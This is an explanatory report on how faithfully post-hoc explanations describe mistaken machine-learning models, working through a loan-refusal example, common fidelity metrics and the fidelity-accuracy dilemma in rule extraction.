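# Explanation fidelity when the model is wrong: what users prefer and how model performance can guide the measurement

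## The problem: a faithful account of a mistaken model

Banks, hospitals and courts use machine-learning models, which are programs fitted to past examples, to help decide who gets a loan, a treatment or bail. Many of these models are too complicated for a person to read, so researchers have built methods that describe what a model does. The model being described is called the target model. A post-hoc explanation is a description that a separate method produces after the target model is trained. Researchers generally want it to be faithful, meaning it matches the model's actual behaviour.

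When a model is wrong, a faithful explanation describes its bad reasons. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, listed this among their field's open problems. They doubted that people always prefer faithful explanations, and they wanted the model's performance to somehow guide how faithfulness is measured.

### A refused loan

In July 2015 a Finnish man in his thirties with no record of payment defaults tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused him. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, an outside scoring service had rated him on his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue, and the company never looked at his income. A woman or a Swedish speaker in his position would have got the loan. When he asked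 for reasons, the company first replied that it didn't have to give any, then pointed to the statistical rating. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of 100,000 euros.

Nobody knows whether the man would have repaid, because the company never lent him the money. The tribunal did hold that a person's ability to repay cannot be deduced from where they live. To simplify, suppose a lender refuses an applicant who would have repaid in full, because its model puts a heavy penalty on her postcode.

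A post-hoc explanation of this refusal could take two common forms. A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a short set of rules or a linear formula, fitted to imitate the target model's outputs. Here it might contain the rule "refuse if the postcode is on this list". An attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to an output. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, treat an attribution method as a function that turns an input with d features into d scores. In the loan case, the postcode would have the largest score.

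Fidelity, which many authors call faithfulness, is the degree to which an explanation of either form matches the target model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast fidelity with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model got the case right.

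Usefulness is how much an explanation measurably improves what a person does, for example by helping a loan officer overturn a wrong refusal. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system to show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users believe the content-word highlights because they look better, and so do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

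### Four combinations

The loan case involves two comparisons, one between the model and the world and one between the explanation and the model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, treat them as two links of a chain. Write f for the true rule (who would repay), h for the target model and E(h) for the explanation. Reliability is how well h agrees with f. Fidelity is how well E(h) agrees with h, and does not depend on f. The model errs on an applicant x when h(x) ≠ f(x), but an explanation can be faithful or unfaithful whether or not the model errs.

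| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model right: the applicant would have defaulted | The notice lists her missed payments, which did drive the score. A reader learns what the model relied on. | The notice lists something else. A reader gets a correct decision and a false picture of the model. |
| Model wrong: the applicant would have repaid | The notice lists her postcode. A reader who knows that postcodes are poor evidence learns what went wrong. | The notice lists high debts. A reader learns nothing true about the model and gains a reason to accept the error. |

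When the model is right, an unfaithful explanation can do harm in two ways. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that it may lead people to distrust good outputs. If the explanation sounds sensible, the loan officer still makes the right decision on the current application, but learns a rule that the model does not follow and may misjudge the next one.

A faithful explanation of a correct output has limits too. Oh and Jin argue that even perfect reliability and perfect fidelity would not show that the world works the way the model does. A model might predict defaults well from the age of an applicant's car. A faithful attribution would show that the model relies on car age, but this would not be evidence that old cars cause people to default.

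A correct output also doesn't imply sensible reasons. Wang and Wang took an untrained image classifier, which got about 0.1% of test images right, and altered the images too slightly for a person to see. The same untrained network then classified 99.96% of them correctly. A faithful account of those correct answers ought to look absurd. Their version of the table therefore sorts models by whether the mechanism is plausible, while the table above sorts them by whether the output is right.

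The first hard case is the faithful explanation of an error. A reader who sees the postcode at the top of the list may conclude that the explanation method has malfunctioned. Some published scores can also rate a faithful explanation as bad when the flaw is in the model. Wang and Wang showed this with a linear model that recognises handwritten digits, where multiplying each weight by its pixel gives an exactly faithful attribution. They raised the weight on the top-left corner pixel by the same amount for every digit, which changed no decision and left accuracy at 79.51%. They then applied the Pointing Game, a test of whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box that people drew around the object. The score fell from 100% to 0% because of the change to the model, although the attribution was exact both times.

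Yet the faithful account is the one the refused applicant can use, though what she can learn from it depends on what she already knows. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) separate three things a person might come to understand: the true rule, the model's rule, and where the two differ. Most explanation methods work from the model's rule alone. Using causal diagrams, they show that without some assumption about people's own intuitions for the task, such explanations can improve a person's grasp of the model's rule but not of the true rule or the model's errors. If an explanation cites the applicant's postcode, for example, she can recognise the mistake only if she already believes that postcodes do little to predict repayment.

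Credit law in the United States favors fidelity here. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's commentary on refusal notices, requires a lender to disclose the factors it actually scored. For example, if the age of an applicant's car counted against her, the lender must name that factor even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to her. The lender need not describe how or why it counted against her.

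The other hard case is an unfaithful explanation that gives sensible reasons for an error. The model penalises the applicant's postcode, but the notice lists high debts as the reason, so neither the applicant nor the loan officer has cause to look further. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on explanations that language models write about their own answers, reports the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make a wrong prediction look right.

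In an Austrian dispute, a customer received an apparently unfaithful account of an automated credit assessment. A mobile operator had refused her a contract costing 10 euros a month after the assessment, which was carried out by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. However, the information she received, including her score, showed very good credit standing. The Vienna court handling the case saw clear indications that this information was false. The customer could see that it did not fit the refusal, but a false account that did fit would have been much harder to notice. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people in her position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". It added that the explanation must be concise and intelligible, and that handing over a complex formula does not satisfy this.

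### Three properties and a weighted sum

Most models have no list of correct explanations to grade against, and users differ in what they want. An engineer checking a self-driving car may welcome a sophisticated explanation, while the driver needs a short one. Yang and colleagues therefore proposed grading explanations on three properties instead.

Generalizability is how well the knowledge in an explanation applies to new cases. An evaluator can test a surrogate by using it in place of the model and measuring its task accuracy, which is how often it gives the true answer on test data. Fidelity is how faithful an explanation is to the target model. Evaluators compare a surrogate's predictions with the target's, or they mask the inputs that an attribution marks as important and measure how much the target's output changes. Persuasibility is how well people understand an explanation and how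 much they respond to it. Evaluators measure it by comparing explanations with human annotations, such as boxes drawn around objects, or by running user studies.

The definition of persuasibility combines usefulness, subjective satisfaction and comprehensibility. This may be harmless in most cases, but it does harm when an explanation satisfies users without being useful to them. For example, a convincing but false reason for wrongly refusing a loan can satisfy a loan officer and make her decision worse.

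The paper arranges the properties in three tiers, with generalizability at the bottom, fidelity in the middle and persuasibility at the top. Model developers care more about the lower two and ordinary users more about the top one. An evaluator can then combine the tiers, for instance by a weighted sum, with weights that depend on the application and the users. The paper gives no values for the weights and does not write the sum out, but it would be

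Q = w₁G + w₂F + w₃P,

where G, F and P are the three scores and the weights add up to 1.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of such a sum when the model is mistaken. Surrogate A copies the loan model's postcode rule. It agrees with the model on 95% of applications, predicts repayment correctly on 70%, and scores 0.3 out of 1 for persuasibility. Surrogate B ignores postcodes and uses debts and income. It agrees with the model on 75% of applications, predicts repayment correctly on 80%, and scores 0.8 for persuasibility. With equal weights, A's total is 0.65 and B's is about 0.78, so the evaluator picks the surrogate that conceals the postcode rule. If the other two tiers share the remaining weight equally, A scores higher only when fidelity carries more than 60% of the total weight.

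The framework therefore accounts for a model's errors in its bottom tier, because a surrogate that closely copies a bad model inherits its mistakes. The errors do not change the fidelity score itself. It is doubtful that even the bottom tier can account for them when the explanation is a single applicant's attribution, because an attribution is not a model that can be run on test data, and the paper lists the generalizability of such local explanations as a separate open problem.

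### Two questions in one passage

Section 4.2.2 of the paper, on post-hoc fidelity, covers mistaken models. Evaluators usually assume that the target model is well trained and makes reasonable decisions, but this is hard to achieve in practice. An explanation may therefore be highly faithful and still be of low quality because the model performs poorly. Yang and colleagues conclude that a new method for helping people select good explanations should consider both the model and the explanation. They identify the key problem as how to use model performance to guide the measurement of fidelity.

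Earlier, in section 2.2, the same paper states that faithful explanation is "always preferred by human" because it captures the model's decision process and shows the correct evidence for a prediction. But if the model based its decision on a postcode, a faithful explanation shows the poor evidence the model used. The claim holds, if at all, only for a model that reasons well, and section 4.2.2 drops that assumption. Neither section reports an experiment on preference. The paper's introduction cites a user study in which satisfaction with explanations had no clear relation to accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with "always".

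The passage in section 4.2.2 conflates two questions that need different kinds of answer. The first is what people prefer when a model errs, which experiments with users can settle. Those experiments must measure preference separately from usefulness, because people may like an explanation that misleads them. The second is whether a model's errors should lower an explanation's score. This is a question about measurement, and no survey of preferences can decide it, because the postcode explanation would still be an accurate account of what the model did even if every loan officer disliked it.

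Several authors would say that model performance should not guide the measurement of fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg want true labels kept out of fidelity tests because wrong predictions need explaining just as much as right ones. Wang and Wang attribute any mismatch between an explanation and prior knowledge to the model, and think explanations should reveal such mismatches. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, reports a similar complaint, that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable tests the model's accuracy rather than the explanation's fidelity.

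These objections seem right about fidelity in the strict sense. They leave room for a separately named score for explanations people can act on, but the usefulness of such a score depends largely on who wants the explanation. Chen and colleagues observe that loan officers mainly want to understand the true rule, while loan applicants may care more about the model's rule, especially its errors, because they want to appeal. A score that penalizes faithful accounts of errors might serve the officer, but it would hide the explanation the applicant most needs.

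Yang and colleagues give no formula for including model performance in a fidelity score, and "model performance" could mean either overall accuracy or correctness on the case at hand. If a model is right on 950 of 1,000 applications, the explanation of a wrongful refusal might keep 95% of its fidelity score under the first meaning and none of it under the second.

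## How fidelity is computed without the true answer

Evaluators commonly use five scores to measure fidelity: surrogate agreement, infidelity, sufficiency, comprehensiveness and the deletion test. All five compare an explanation with the target model's outputs, without using the true answer. A single refused loan application can show how each one works.

### A small example

Suppose a lender's model uses an applicant's postcode, debts, income and length of credit history to calculate a refusal score, and the lender refuses anyone who scores 10 or more. It refuses an applicant who scores 20, but she would have repaid, so the refusal is an error. An evaluator replaces some of her details with those of a typical approved applicant and records the new score.

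| Details that remain her own | Refusal score |
|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
| All but postcode | 8 |
| All but debts | 17 |
| All but income | 18 |
| All but credit history | 19 |
| Postcode and debts | 1 |
| Debts and income | 7 |
| Income and credit history | 6 |
| Postcode and credit history | 5 |
| Any one detail, or none | 0 |

The scores come from a constructed example in Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. This report adds the loan story and the cut-off of 10. The two remaining pairs of details are not used in what follows. Dividing each score by 20 would give a probability of refusal.

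### Agreement with a surrogate

The obvious test of a surrogate is how often it gives the same output as the target model. According to *Explaining and visualizing black-box models through counterfactual paths* (2023), this agreement is what researchers mainly mean by fidelity. For a surrogate g and a target model h over n inputs, it is

agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[g(xᵢ) = h(xᵢ)],

where the bracket counts 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they do not.

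The rule "refuse if the postcode is on this list" makes the same decision as the model on the original application and on the four versions with one detail replaced, so agreement is 5 out of 5. The model accepts all four listed versions with two details replaced, but the rule refuses the two that keep her postcode, so agreement over all nine versions is 7 out of 9.

Some surrogates output a number instead of a decision. Evaluators then often use R², which is 1 when the surrogate reproduces the model's scores s exactly and falls as its errors grow:

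R² = 1 − Σᵢ (s(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σᵢ (s(xᵢ) − s̄)²,

where s̄ is the average score. Consider a linear surrogate that starts at 2 and adds 12 for her postcode, 3 for her debts, 2 for her income and 1 for her credit history. It reproduces the first five scores in the table exactly, so its R² on them is 1. Over the nine versions its R² is only 0.14, largely because it predicts 17 for the version that keeps her postcode and debts, where the model gives 1. A surrogate's fidelity therefore depends heavily on how far from the original input the evaluator looks.

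A high R² also doesn't show that the surrogate relies on the right feature. Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021), in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, tested this on a neural network that detects singing in music. They explained its outputs with LIME, a popular method that blanks out random parts of an input, records the target model's outputs and fits a linear surrogate to them. They slightly changed recordings so that the network gave the wrong answer, then kept only the part of each change that fell within one of 20 blocks of time and frequency. If the change in that block alone still caused the error, they knew that a correct explanation had to include that block.

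LIME identified the right block for fewer than half of the excerpts. Its R² was only slightly higher on average when it was right, and the ranges for right and wrong explanations overlapped strongly, so a user could not have used this fidelity score to tell them apart. In an earlier, easier test, the researchers drew symbols on the spectrogram, the picture of the sound that the network takes as input. LIME found the drawings, and its R² was relatively high.

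The test is from 2021 and covers one explanation method, one type of network and only errors that the researchers induced. LIME also blanks out a whole block, including the original sound, while the researchers only added something faint to that sound, so the two interventions do not quite match. The test is still useful evidence because the cause of a model's error is seldom known so exactly.

### Forecasting the change in output

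One can also read an attribution as a set of forecasts. If the postcode has a score of 12, replacing it should lower the refusal score by 12. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined infidelity as the average squared gap between the forecast change and the observed one:

infidelity = E[(I·φ − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²].

Here x is the input, s is the model's score for the output being explained, and φ is the list of attributions. I is a change to the input, drawn from a distribution the evaluator chooses. The product I·φ is the sum of each feature's change times its attribution. Lower infidelity is better.

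Suppose the evaluator replaces one of the applicant's details at a time, choosing each with equal probability. The refusal score falls by 12 when the postcode is replaced, 3 for debts, 2 for income and 1 for credit history. An attribution of (12, 3, 2, 1) matches these drops exactly, so its infidelity is 0. An attribution of (2, 4, 3, 1) is off by 10, 1, 1 and 0, so its infidelity is the mean squared error, (100 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 25.5.

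The evaluator's choice of changes to the input partly determines which attribution method scores best. Yeh and colleagues proved that several well-known methods each reach the lowest possible infidelity under some choice. Tiny changes to one feature at a time favour the gradient, which is the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature. Removing whole features one at a time favours occlusion, which records each resulting drop in the output. A particular weighting of groups of features favours Shapley values, which divide the output among the features by averaging over many combinations.

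With many features, evaluators estimate the average from a random sample of changes, so the result varies with the sample. Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, ran the model 640 times to get a dependable estimate on images of skin lesions. Their alternative needed 40 runs and no random sampling.

### Keeping or removing the chosen features

Other scores test which features an explanation selects and ignore the exact numbers. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, proposed two. The explanations are rationales, meaning passages that are supposed to support the output. If R is the rationale, the scores are

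sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone),

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R).

In both measures, s is the probability of the class the model predicted for the full text, and the evaluator uses that same class when the text changes. A good rationale has low sufficiency because the model can produce nearly the same output from the rationale alone, and high comprehensiveness because the model's confidence drops when the rationale is removed.

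To score an attribution this way, an evaluator takes its k highest features as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues set k to the average length of the passages that people had marked in the same dataset, so human judgment affects their test only through that length. With k = 2, the rationale for the attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) is postcode and debts. Keeping only these two features lowers the refusal score from 20 to 1, so sufficiency is 19, which is very poor. Removing them lowers the score from 20 to 6, so comprehensiveness is 14. The score evidently could not reach 20 without the postcode, but postcode and debts alone cannot produce the refusal.

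A deletion test avoids having to fix k. The evaluator removes features in order of importance and averages the drop over all the steps:

deletion score = (1/(L + 1)) Σₖ [s(x) − s(x without Rₖ)], for k = 0 to L,

where Rₖ holds the k most important features. Higher is better, since removing important features first should lower the score early. For the attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) the refusal score goes from 20 to 8, 6, 0 and 0. The drops are 0, 12, 14, 20 and 20, and their average is 13.2.

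For long texts, DeYoung and colleagues removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words instead. On a model that classifies movie reviews, LIME's ranking scored 0.187 on this test, compared with 0.058 for a random ranking.

### An error scores like a correct answer

None of these formulas uses the true answer. The sufficiency and comprehensiveness formulas use the predicted class, whether or not it is right. If the applicant would have defaulted, the refusal would be correct, but every number above would be the same.

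Jacovi and Goldberg want fidelity measured this way. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) likewise states that a good explanation method must have fidelity "for both good and bad models".

Average scores can still differ between errors and correct outputs because the formulas include the model's confidence. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output's probability falls, so it can be at most 0.55 for a refusal made with probability 0.55 and at most 0.95 for one made with probability 0.95. If a model is less confident when it is wrong, explanations of its errors will tend to score lower even when they are equally faithful.

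Something like this may explain why DeYoung and colleagues noticed in *ERASER* that, for models that did badly at their task, real explanations scored little better than random ones. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, where the model's F1 (a measure of task performance that runs from 0 to 1) was 0.429, deletion scores ranged from −0.002 to 0.046, against −0.001 for random rankings. The pattern did not hold on a set of common-sense questions, where the model's accuracy was only 0.487 but LIME scored 0.223 and random rankings 0.072. The datasets also differ in text length and subject, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the models' performance.

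### Inputs unlike the training data

Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and deletion tests require the evaluator to remove part of the input, which in practice means replacing it with something else. The replacement may be a black patch in an image, a blank token in a text, or another person's income in a loan application that still lists the applicant's own mortgage. The model never saw such inputs in training, so its output may change because an important feature is missing or just because the new input is unfamiliar. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, describe this as a major concern with tests that alter inputs without adapting the model. An older remedy is to retrain the model on the altered data and measure its accuracy, but this can also mislead, because features with negative attributions stay in the data and may reveal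 the answer.

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) tried to prepare the model for altered inputs by further training a copy of it on inputs with random parts removed, up to a fixed share β of each input. Because these removals do not depend on any explanation, the same copy can be used to test every explanation method without favouring any. To test an explanation, they remove a random portion of its highest-ranked features, but never more than the share β of the whole input. For example, suppose an explanation marks 400 of an image's 1,000 pixels and the evaluator wants to remove half of those 400. With β at 10%, the test removes 100 of them at random instead of 200.

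Finally, they compare the copy's accuracy before and after the removal. Unlike the five scores above, F-Fidelity is therefore a label-based score, meaning its formula contains the true answer. The repair does not require the true answer, since an evaluator could instead measure the change in the copy's predicted output.

Zheng and colleagues checked the method on explanations whose correct ranking was known. They made these by taking explanations from an established method and replacing 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of each with random noise. A sound test should rank the noisier versions lower. They did this for explanation sizes from 5% to 95% of the input and correlated each test's ranking with the known one. The table gives their results for image classifiers when the test removes important features. A correlation of −1 means the test recovered the correct order in full, and +1 means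 it reversed the order.

| Images and explanation method | Full removal | Random partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.68 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.69 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

In the second row, full removal, the usual kind of deletion test, mostly ranked the noisier explanations higher, while F-Fidelity got the order mostly right. The extra training made a difference only in this row, since random partial removal did equally well without it in the other three. The training also helped on sensor data from boilers. In the test that keeps the important features and removes others, where the best result is +1, the correlation was 0.22 with full removal, 0.53 with random partial removal and 0.86 with F-Fidelity. On two text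 datasets with a small recurrent network, the older tests already recovered the order almost perfectly, and F-Fidelity did not improve on them.

These results are good, but the check is fairly easy. It shows that a test can detect added noise, but not that it can detect a false explanation that looks sensible. F-Fidelity also has a problem when the model is wrong, because it tests the retrained copy, which may not make the same mistakes. If the lender's model refuses a good applicant and the copy accepts her, the evaluator learns little from testing the copy about why the lender's model refused her.

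### Four scores, four rankings

Fidelity scores could disagree even if the altered inputs were guaranteed to be familiar to the model. Shanklin and colleagues break eight published scores down into three components. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the evaluator runs the model. The assessment is the rule for what counts as a good result on each input, such as a large drop in the model's score or an accurate forecast. The aggregation is how the results are combined, usually by averaging. Comprehensiveness and the deletion test, for instance, share an assessment and differ only in their comparisons.

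They then prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The proof uses the loan example with three rival attributions. Each row below gives the attribution's two highest features, then its values for postcode, debts, income and credit history. The deletion scores are not part of the proof but follow from the same numbers.

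| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Deletion test (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode and debts (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 | 13.2 |
| Debts and income (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 | 11.6 |
| Income and credit history (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 | 12.2 |

The four scores rank the three attributions in four different orders. The attribution to postcode and debts comes first on infidelity and the deletion test, the one to debts and income comes first on sufficiency, and the one to income and credit history comes first on comprehensiveness.

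Changing only the comparisons can also reverse a ranking. If the evaluator replaces two details at a time, using the four pairs listed in the table of refusal scores, the postcode attribution still ranks first, with an infidelity of 89.25. But the income and credit history attribution (107.25) now ranks above the debts and income attribution (113.25).

The disagreement arises because the details interact. Her postcode adds 12 to the refusal score when her other three details are present but almost nothing when only her debts are present. If each detail added a fixed amount regardless of the others, sufficiency and comprehensiveness would always agree, because the score lost by removing the rationale and the score lost by keeping only the rationale would always add up to the same total. The proof shows that reversals can happen but not how often, and a model with weak interactions may produce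 few.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues seem to have assumed that fidelity scores are imperfect readings of a single quantity, so that better measurement would bring them together. They tested four scores, including infidelity and a deletion test, on decision trees, whose decisions a person can trace step by step. They derived explanations from the trees themselves and treated them as perfect, so any score that rated them less than perfect had to be faulty. All four did, and the best was 30% off. They concluded that current fidelity scores are not reliable enough for real use.

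That conclusion may be too strong. Their explanations listed the pixels the tree used and weighted them by impurity, a measure of how mixed the examples are at each step of the tree. Such an explanation can correctly describe which pixels the tree used but still poorly predict how the output changes when someone alters a pixel.

Iselborn and colleagues found a clearer case of the same problem. In a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, and it correctly describes how the output responds to a small change. Yet on linear models for loan repayment and skin lesions, the gradient ranked barely above random attributions in a deletion test. This is because deletion measures a feature's weight multiplied by the distance between the feature's value and the replacement value. If an applicant's income already equals the replacement value, deleting it does nothing, however large its weight.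 Neither result is a measurement error, because the gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes but not of deletions.

Shanklin and colleagues therefore argue that the requirement of faithfulness is incomplete. An evaluator is supposed to check the explanation's claim against the model's behaviour, but an attribution could be read as a forecast, a ranking, or a selection of features that are necessary or sufficient. They think the explanation's use should determine which claim to check, and they try this out on credit refusal notices. In the loan example, an applicant who wants to appeal may need to know which single detail would have changed the decision. Only her postcode would have, since replacing it lowers the score to 8, below the cut-off, while replacing any other detail leaves it at 17 or more. Infidelity with one replacement at a time is therefore a sensible measure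 for her purpose, unlike sufficiency. Choosing a measure by its use seems better than looking for one correct score, although many uses will not point so clearly to a particular measure.

Weighting fidelity scores by the model's performance cannot show which of the three attributions is the most faithful. If an evaluator multiplies each score by the model's accuracy, all three attributions get the same factor because they explain the same model, so every column of the table keeps its order. The order also stays the same if the weight depends on whether this particular refusal was correct, unless the weight is zero, in which case all three tie.

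Weighting can change the ranking of explanations of different models, but the result depends on which fidelity score the evaluator weights. With infidelity, where lower values are better, weighting favors the explanation of the less accurate model. An infidelity of 25.5 becomes 24.2 for a model with 95% accuracy and 17.9 for a model with 70% accuracy.

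## Why matching the model and being right pull apart

An evaluator can score a surrogate for both fidelity and task accuracy on the same test data. Agreeing with the target model raises both scores when the model is right, but it raises fidelity and lowers accuracy when the model is wrong.

Researchers noticed this conflict in rule extraction, which turns a trained model into rules that people can read. Work on rule extraction began in the late 1980s with neural networks, which store what they have learned in many connections. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, a method that writes the rules as a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to a classification.

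TREPAN runs the network on the training examples and grows a tree that reproduces the network's outputs. When too few examples reach a branch, it generates artificial ones and runs the network on those too, so in the published experiments it always had at least 1,000 examples before choosing the next question. It extends the branch where the tree's fidelity could improve most, which it finds by multiplying the share of cases that reach each branch by the tree's rate of disagreement with the network there.

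The true answers are not used to grow the tree. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021) note in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* that fitting a surrogate to the model's outputs instead of the true answers can substantially improve fidelity.

### Zhou's added test case

In *Rule Extraction*, Zhou (2004) examined the four criteria that researchers then used to grade extracted rules: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Consistency meant that separate training sessions produce rules that classify the test cases alike. Evaluators measured comprehensibility by counting the rules and the conditions in each rule. Researchers were supposed to pursue all four criteria at once, but Zhou argued that this is often impossible.

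With f for the true rule, h for the target model and g for the surrogate, as before, Zhou's two definitions are

fidelity = 1 − Prob[g(x) ≠ h(x)],

accuracy = 1 − Prob[g(x) ≠ f(x)],

where x is a case from the test set.

Suppose we add a test case t that the network gets wrong, so that h(t) ≠ f(t), and someone can adjust the rules to handle it. In the loan example, t could be an applicant whom the model refuses although she would have repaid. Say the rules agreed with the model on 90 of the first 100 applications and were correct on 90 as well. If they also refuse her, fidelity rises to 91 out of 101 and accuracy falls to 90 out of 101. If they approve her, the two figures are swapped.

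Zhou called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. He had encountered it in an algorithm he and his colleagues published in 2003. One configuration produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, another produced rules with moderate fidelity and high accuracy, and the original paper did not settle which was better. Several other researchers had extracted rules that were more accurate than the network. Zhou pointed out that raising such rules to 100% fidelity would lower their accuracy to the network's.

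The argument holds only for cases that the model gets wrong. If a surrogate disagrees with the model on a case that the model gets right, correcting the surrogate raises both fidelity and accuracy. A crude surrogate usually has many such cases, so the two scores can rise together for a long time as it improves. This may be why researchers reported both scores for years without noticing a problem.

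### How far apart the two scores can be

When there are only two possible answers, such as "repay" and "default", simple arithmetic limits how far the surrogate's accuracy can stray. Let a be the model's accuracy, F the surrogate's fidelity and r the surrogate's accuracy. Let u be the share of all cases where the surrogate departs from a correct output, and v the share where it departs from an error. With two answers, any departure from an error is correct, so

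u + v = 1 − F,

r = a − u + v.

The surrogate is least accurate when its departures spoil as many correct outputs as possible. If there are enough correct outputs to absorb them all, then v = 0 and r = a + F − 1. If there are not, the remaining departures must fall on errors and correct them, which gives r = 1 − a − F. The surrogate is most accurate when its departures correct as many errors as possible. If F is at least as large as a, all of them can fall on errors, and r = 1 − (F − a). If F is smaller than a, the surrogate corrects every error and spoils some correct outputs as well, and r = 1 − (a − F). Together these give

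|a + F − 1| ≤ r ≤ 1 − |a − F|.

Suppose a model is right on 800 of 1,000 cases, and two new surrogates, A and B, each agree with it on 900. The bounds allow each surrogate an accuracy between 0.70 and 0.90. Surrogate A has an accuracy of 0.70, and surrogate B has an accuracy of 0.90.

| | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the model's 800 correct outputs | 700 | 800 |
| Agrees with the model's 200 errors | 200 | 100 |
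| Fidelity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Task accuracy | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Fidelity on correct cases | 0.875 | 1.00 |
| Fidelity on errors | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The last two rows show fidelity separately for the cases the model gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Surrogate A reproduces all of the model's mistakes, while surrogate B reproduces only half of them. Both have the same plain fidelity, but a score that gave more weight to the model's correct cases would favor B.

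The possible gap shrinks as fidelity rises. With the same model and a fidelity of 0.99, the surrogate's accuracy must lie between 0.79 and 0.81. The dilemma therefore matters most for surrogates that are simple enough to read, because they fail to reproduce a noticeable share of the model's behaviour. With more than two possible answers, the upper limit stays the same, but the lower limit can fall to zero when a and F are small, because the surrogate can replace one wrong answer with another.

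The same equations give the fidelity on errors from three numbers that many papers publish:

fidelity on errors = ½ + (F − r) / (2(1 − a)).

If a surrogate's accuracy equals its fidelity, as with surrogate B, it copied exactly half of the model's errors. If its accuracy is higher than its fidelity, it copied fewer than half.

Craven and Shavlik published the three numbers for TREPAN on four datasets: heart-disease patients, promoters (a type of DNA sequence), protein-coding regions of DNA, and US Congressional voting records. The last three columns below are this report's own calculations, assuming each task has two possible answers.

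| Dataset | Network accuracy | Tree's fidelity | Tree's accuracy | Possible range for the tree's accuracy | Fidelity on correct cases | Fidelity on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 94.1% | 81.8% | 78.6–90.4% | 95% | 90% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 85.7% | 87.6% | 76.3–95.1% | 90% | 40% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 92.4% | 91.4% | 86.5–98.3% | 95% | 58% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 95.9% | 90.8% | 88.1–96.3% | 97% | 83% |

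In all four datasets, the tree copied the network's errors less reliably than its correct outputs. Craven and Shavlik's description of the trees as close approximations of their networks is fair overall, but someone who used the promoter tree to find the network's errors would have missed more than half of them.

A likely reason is that a small tree, limited here to 15 questions, smooths over irregular parts of the network's behaviour, where many of its errors lie. The promoter figure is rough because the network made only about 44 errors on 468 examples. The 58% for the protein-coding set should be fairly stable, since the network made about 1,180 errors on 20,000 examples. These are small networks from 1995, and the pattern may be weaker or stronger in modern models.

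### Replacing the model or explaining it

Zhou thought the dilemma arose because researchers had confused two goals. Some want an accurate system that people can read, and they use the network only to find good rules. Zhou called this rule extraction *using* neural networks and argued that fidelity should not be used to judge the rules, because nobody will need the network once the rules are in use. Others want to understand how a trained network works. Zhou called this rule extraction *for* neural networks and argued that accuracy should not be used to judge the rules in this case.

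In the example above, a lender that plans to replace its model with readable rules should choose surrogate B, which is right more often than the model. An auditor who wants to know how the model treats applicants should choose surrogate A, which makes all the mistakes the model makes. But following Zhou's advice exactly would not lead the auditor to A, because the two surrogates have the same fidelity.

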